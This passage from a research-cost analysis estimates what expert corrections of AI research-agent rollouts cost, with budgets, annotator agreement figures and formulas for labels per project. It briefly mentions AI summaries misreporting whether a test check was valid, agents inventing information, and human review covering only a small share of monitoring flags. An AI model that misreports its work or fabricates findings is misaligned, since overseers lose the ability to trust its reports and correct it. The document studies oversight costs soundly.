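Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while their agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees. A researcher could spend up to eight hours on one idea, so an idea could cost $1,200, and a second expert reviewed every submission. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $12.66 per log, or roughly $19 to $25 an hour, to find errors in the logs of AI agents that searched the web or fixed software. That work required experience in software engineering and debugging, whereas correcting a research project also requires knowledge of the field.

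The annotators took about 30 minutes to label a web-search log and 40 to label a software log. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, brought the total to nearly two hours per log. In a sample of 63 logs, the checkers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the steps. If every log went through all four rounds, the checkers spent about 80 minutes for each step they changed.

Finding the one step that made a run fail takes about as long. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts look for that step in 184 failed runs. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

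Those runs averaged 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected failed runs averaging 156 steps, which would take a little over three hours each to label at the same pace per step. Twenty-two graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. When two students labelled the same run, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

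Other studies found better agreement, measured by κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators with access to the reference solution traced each failure backwards from the failing test and reached a κ of 0.73 on the critical step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for one set of runs and 0.67 for another with longer runs and more code. But the 0.67 excludes runs where no two of the three annotators agreed.

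People agree more easily on whether a run failed than on which decision caused the failure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students gave the same verdict on whether a computer-use agent's run had failed in 89% to 99% of cases. So a researcher can probably tell that the probe project went wrong more reliably than she can trace the problem to decision 12. She can say what should happen at state 34 without tracing the problem, but she has to trace it if the team wants a label for the decision that caused the damage.

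The share of production time that review takes varies widely between tasks. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with professionals on tasks from the professionals' own jobs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts in that study took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, or 27% as long. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers spent a median of 14 minutes checking an agent's findings about the impact of one medical scholar's work, less than 2% of the 15 hours that staff estimated it took to assemble the evidence by hand. Those reviewers could confirm or edit one finding at a time, but someone reviewing a research project may have to compare several files to notice a leaked test set.

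### An illustrative budget

Suppose it takes a researcher three hours to read the record of one rollout and half an hour to decide on and write each correction. The reading time is the same however many corrections she makes, so the price of each one falls quickly:

| Corrections from one project | Total time | Time per correction | Price per correction at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | $525 |
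| 5 | 5.5 hours | 1.1 hours | $165 |
| 10 | 8 hours | 0.8 hours | $120 |
| 50 | 28 hours | 0.56 hours | $84 |

These prices leave out the second researcher. Lijo offers a simple model for deciding how long a person should check something. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/m), where m is the average time needed to find it. Let q be the chance that a correction is wrong, r the time needed to repair it, and c the time lost if nobody notices. Checking is worthwhile only if q is greater than

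q₀ = m/(c − r),

and the best time to spend is m ln(q/q₀).

Suppose m and r are both 15 minutes and a wrong label later wastes five hours of work on the project. Then q₀ is about 5%. If 27% of corrections are wrong, which is how often outsiders chose the wrong plan in *Sci∏vot*, the second researcher should spend about 24 minutes on each. About 5% of the corrections would still be wrong after that. This estimate assumes that looking longer can find every error, but more time may not help if a false note in the record has misled both researchers.

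With five corrections per project, and a rollout that uses the full 48 hours that Chen and colleagues allowed each agent, the budget is:

| Item | Researcher time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | 3 hours | $450 |
| Deciding on five corrections, 20 minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | $250 |
| Writing them, 10 minutes each | 50 minutes | $125 |
| Second researcher's checks | 2 hours | $300 |
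| Model use during the rollout | none | $192 |
| Total | 7.5 hours | $1,317 |

Each correction then costs $263. Reading is the largest item, although the $192 doesn't include GPUs. A project that trains large models could spend far more on GPUs than on people.

### Ten labels from one project

Ten corrections cost $120 each if they come from one project and $525 each if they come from ten. The model learns less from the cheaper ones, because answers about the same damaged project largely repeat one another, so the price difference overstates the saving.

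STAGGER, the method behind the guarantee for corrections, avoids this by asking the expert to label only one state per rollout. Li and Zhang point out that labelling every state of a rollout before updating the model can multiply the number of labels needed by as much as the number of decisions in the rollout. In the worst case, 50 labels from one probe project would therefore be no more useful than one.

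Survey researchers face a similar choice when they decide how many people to interview in each village. Travelling to a village is expensive, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. Let ρ measure the overlap, from 0 if the labels from one project have nothing in common to 1 if they all teach the same thing. By the standard formula for such surveys, k labels are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, ten labels are worth 2.7, and each independent label's worth of information costs 3.0 hours. Four labels are worth 2.1, at 2.4 hours each. A single label costs 3.5 hours.

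If reading a project takes three hours and each correction takes half an hour, the best number of labels per project is about √(6(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ measures how much corrections from the same project overlap. That gives seven labels when ρ is 0.1, four when it is 0.3, and two or three when it is 0.5. The formula was made for estimating averages, not for training models, and ρ is unknown for research corrections. A team could estimate it by comparing an imitator trained on ten labels from each of ten projects with another trained on one label from each of 100. Until then, labelling three to seven well-separated states per project seems sensible.

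### Whether a correction costs less than a demonstrated decision

Li and Zhang assume that C, the cost of a correction relative to a demonstrated decision, is at least 1, because they expect labelling a whole rollout to cost more than demonstrating the task once. That is reasonable for driving, where the demonstrator only has to drive. But a researcher who demonstrates a decision also has to write the code, fix it when it breaks and interpret the output, while a researcher who corrects the model only has to say what should be done.

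If d is the researcher time behind each demonstrated decision, a the time needed to read the record, w the time per correction and k the number of corrections from each project, then

C = (a/k + w)/d.

Suppose the 50-decision probe project takes a researcher 80 hours, not counting the time she waits for programs to run. Then d is 1.6 hours, or $240 per decision. With a = 3 and w = 0.5, C depends on the length of the demonstration as follows:

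| Researcher time for one demonstration | C with one correction per project | C with five | C with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 80 hours | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 200 hours | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For the 80-hour project, C falls below 1 with three or more corrections per rollout. The more hands-on work a project needs, the cheaper corrections are by comparison. Including the $192 cost of the rollout raises C from 2.2 to 3.0 with one correction per project, but only from 0.50 to 0.58 with ten.

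Slower reading would reverse the result. Three hours of reading is less than 4% of the 80 hours a demonstration takes. If reading took 27% as long as doing the work, as reviewing did in *GDPval*, it would take nearly 22 hours, and C would be about 1.7 even with ten corrections per project. The researcher would have to give 20 corrections before each one took less time than a demonstrated decision. Faster demonstrations would have a similar effect. If AI tools let a researcher complete the project in 20 hours while still making every decision herself, C would be 2.0 with ten corrections.

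A low C doesn't settle the choice either, because the guarantee for corrections comes from the version with one label per rollout. In that version, C is 2.2 for the 80-hour project, so the condition C < R/μ holds only if no wrong decision can cause more than about 45% of the loss from a ruined project. The C of 0.5 applies to ten labels from the same rollout. If those ten were worth only one, the effective C would be 5, so it lies between 0.5 and 5 depending on how much the labels overlap. Decisions within a demonstration overlap too, so a fair comparison has to measure how much the model learns from each kind of data as well as what the data costs.

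Li and Zhang mention that taking over for a short stretch may be less work than labelling each of its states separately. That makes sense for a robot, where the operator just keeps steering. In research, someone who takes over at state 34 has to do the work behind all 17 remaining decisions. At 1.6 hours each plus three hours of reading, this takes about 30 hours, or 1.8 hours per decision, though she also finds out whether her decisions were right.

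For written answers, the guess is that continuing a model's text in chunks costs less than ten times as much as a full human answer. The chunks together are about as long as one answer, so each chunk would cost less than ten times as much as the same amount of text in a demonstration, which puts C below 10. C could still be well above 1 in write-ups, even if it is below 1 in experiments.

### Costs that money does not remove

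On the budget above, a thousand corrections would cost about $263,000, a small sum for a large AI company. They would also take 1,500 hours of researchers' time. If five suitable people could each spare one day a week, the work would take about nine months.

The researchers qualified to do this labelling already have more to read than they can manage. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work for a few weeks on optimization theory and physical science, and estimate that they would need months to review the results fully. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, which found that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking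 its output. Higher pay might attract more labellers, but it can't quickly produce more people with ten years of experience in a small field, and labelling takes time from their own research.

The labels also lose value as the imitator improves. The 500 answers from the first round of the probe project would take 280 hours and cost $42,000 at the prices above, and most of them could soon be about states that the imitator seldom reaches. Labelling five states per project in that round would cost $8,250 and leave more of the budget for labelling later mistakes. Switching to a new base model can also make the labels less useful, since the new model may make different mistakes.

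Hiring more people can shorten the labelling but not the experiments. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a first draft, and one waited up to another 6.3 hours for usage limits to reset. When projects are that short, labelling is the main delay. Labelling ten rollouts at 7.5 hours each would take one person nearly two weeks, or ten people about a day.

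When projects are as long as those Sun and colleagues supervised, the experiments are the main delay. Five rounds of two-month projects would take at least ten months. A team could shorten later rounds by starting rollouts from saved states partway through old projects. For example, the imitator could start at decision 27 with a sound probe and practise only the fine-tuning stage. But those states come from earlier imitators or the researcher, so the team would still need some complete rollouts to see where the current imitator's early decisions lead.

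### Cheaper ways to get labels

Reading is the largest cost, so an AI-written summary of the record could save money. If it cut reading from three hours to one, five corrections would cost $105 each instead of $165. The annotators in *LongRCA Bench* used such summaries, but only to navigate a run. The summaries described what had happened but didn't identify where the error was, and annotators had to base every label on the original record.

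That restriction is important because models are poor at picking out the step that matters. The best automatic method in the study, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. A summary of the probe project might include the claim that the test script had been checked but omit the edit that made the check worthless. The researcher would then be correcting an inaccurate account of what the imitator did.

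Readers may also check less when they trust the summary. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures against company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. People may react less sharply, but in an experiment Lijo cites, consultants who used AI on a task slightly beyond its abilities finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

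A stronger model could instead draft each correction for the researcher to accept or change. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this approach for coding-agent runs totalling more than 63,000 steps, which would have cost too much to label entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people independently read each failed run and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high (κ between 0.78 and 0.94), but some of it may have come from the model, since both had seen the same draft.

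Having a stronger model draft the corrections saves limited time if the researcher still reads the whole record. Reducing the time per correction from 30 minutes to ten would cut the total for five corrections by only 30%, from 5.5 hours to about 3.8, because the reading still takes three hours. To save more, she would have to trust the drafts without reading everything, and the imitator would then increasingly learn the stronger model's judgement instead of hers.

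*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool in which a model answers each question before the person does, and reports that two models gave the same answer 91% of the time. This doesn't show that the draft answers are right, because models can share mistakes, as all five did on 49 cases in *Sci∏vot*. People agreed with models less often in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), where reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run looking for information the agents had made up. Their agreement with a model's assessment was 64.9% in one group and 59.7% in the other.

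Before accepting a model's labels unchecked, a team would have to audit many of them. Lijo uses the rule that if researchers check n randomly chosen labels and find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 correct labels in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. At $165 per label, those audits would cost about $10,000 and $50,000. The result would apply only to similar decisions, so an audit of data splits would be weak evidence that the model can tell which questions are worth studying. For some of the audited states, the researchers should write their own answers before seeing the draft, so that the team can measure how much the draft influences them.

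Corrections from ordinary supervised work may be the cheapest. A senior researcher who supervises an AI agent has already read the record for her own purposes. If she spends ten extra minutes writing down a correction and her reason for it, the label costs $25, and C is about 0.1 for the 80-hour project. Sun and colleagues obtained their 248 cases from work of this kind, with an average of between nine and ten cases per project, although the number varied widely.

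Such records contain little information about mistakes the supervisor missed or decisions she approved without comment, and a busy project may fill the dataset with one person's habits. Sun and colleagues also had to leave out corrections when they couldn't recover the state of the project or connect the correction to an error.

A team could avoid some of these losses by automatically saving the project whenever the supervisor sends an instruction and asking her for a one-line reason while she still remembers it. It could also ask her about one random state a week, including states where she saw nothing wrong. If she has already done the reading, each answer would take half an hour and cost $75, and the answers would show how often her ordinary corrections miss something.
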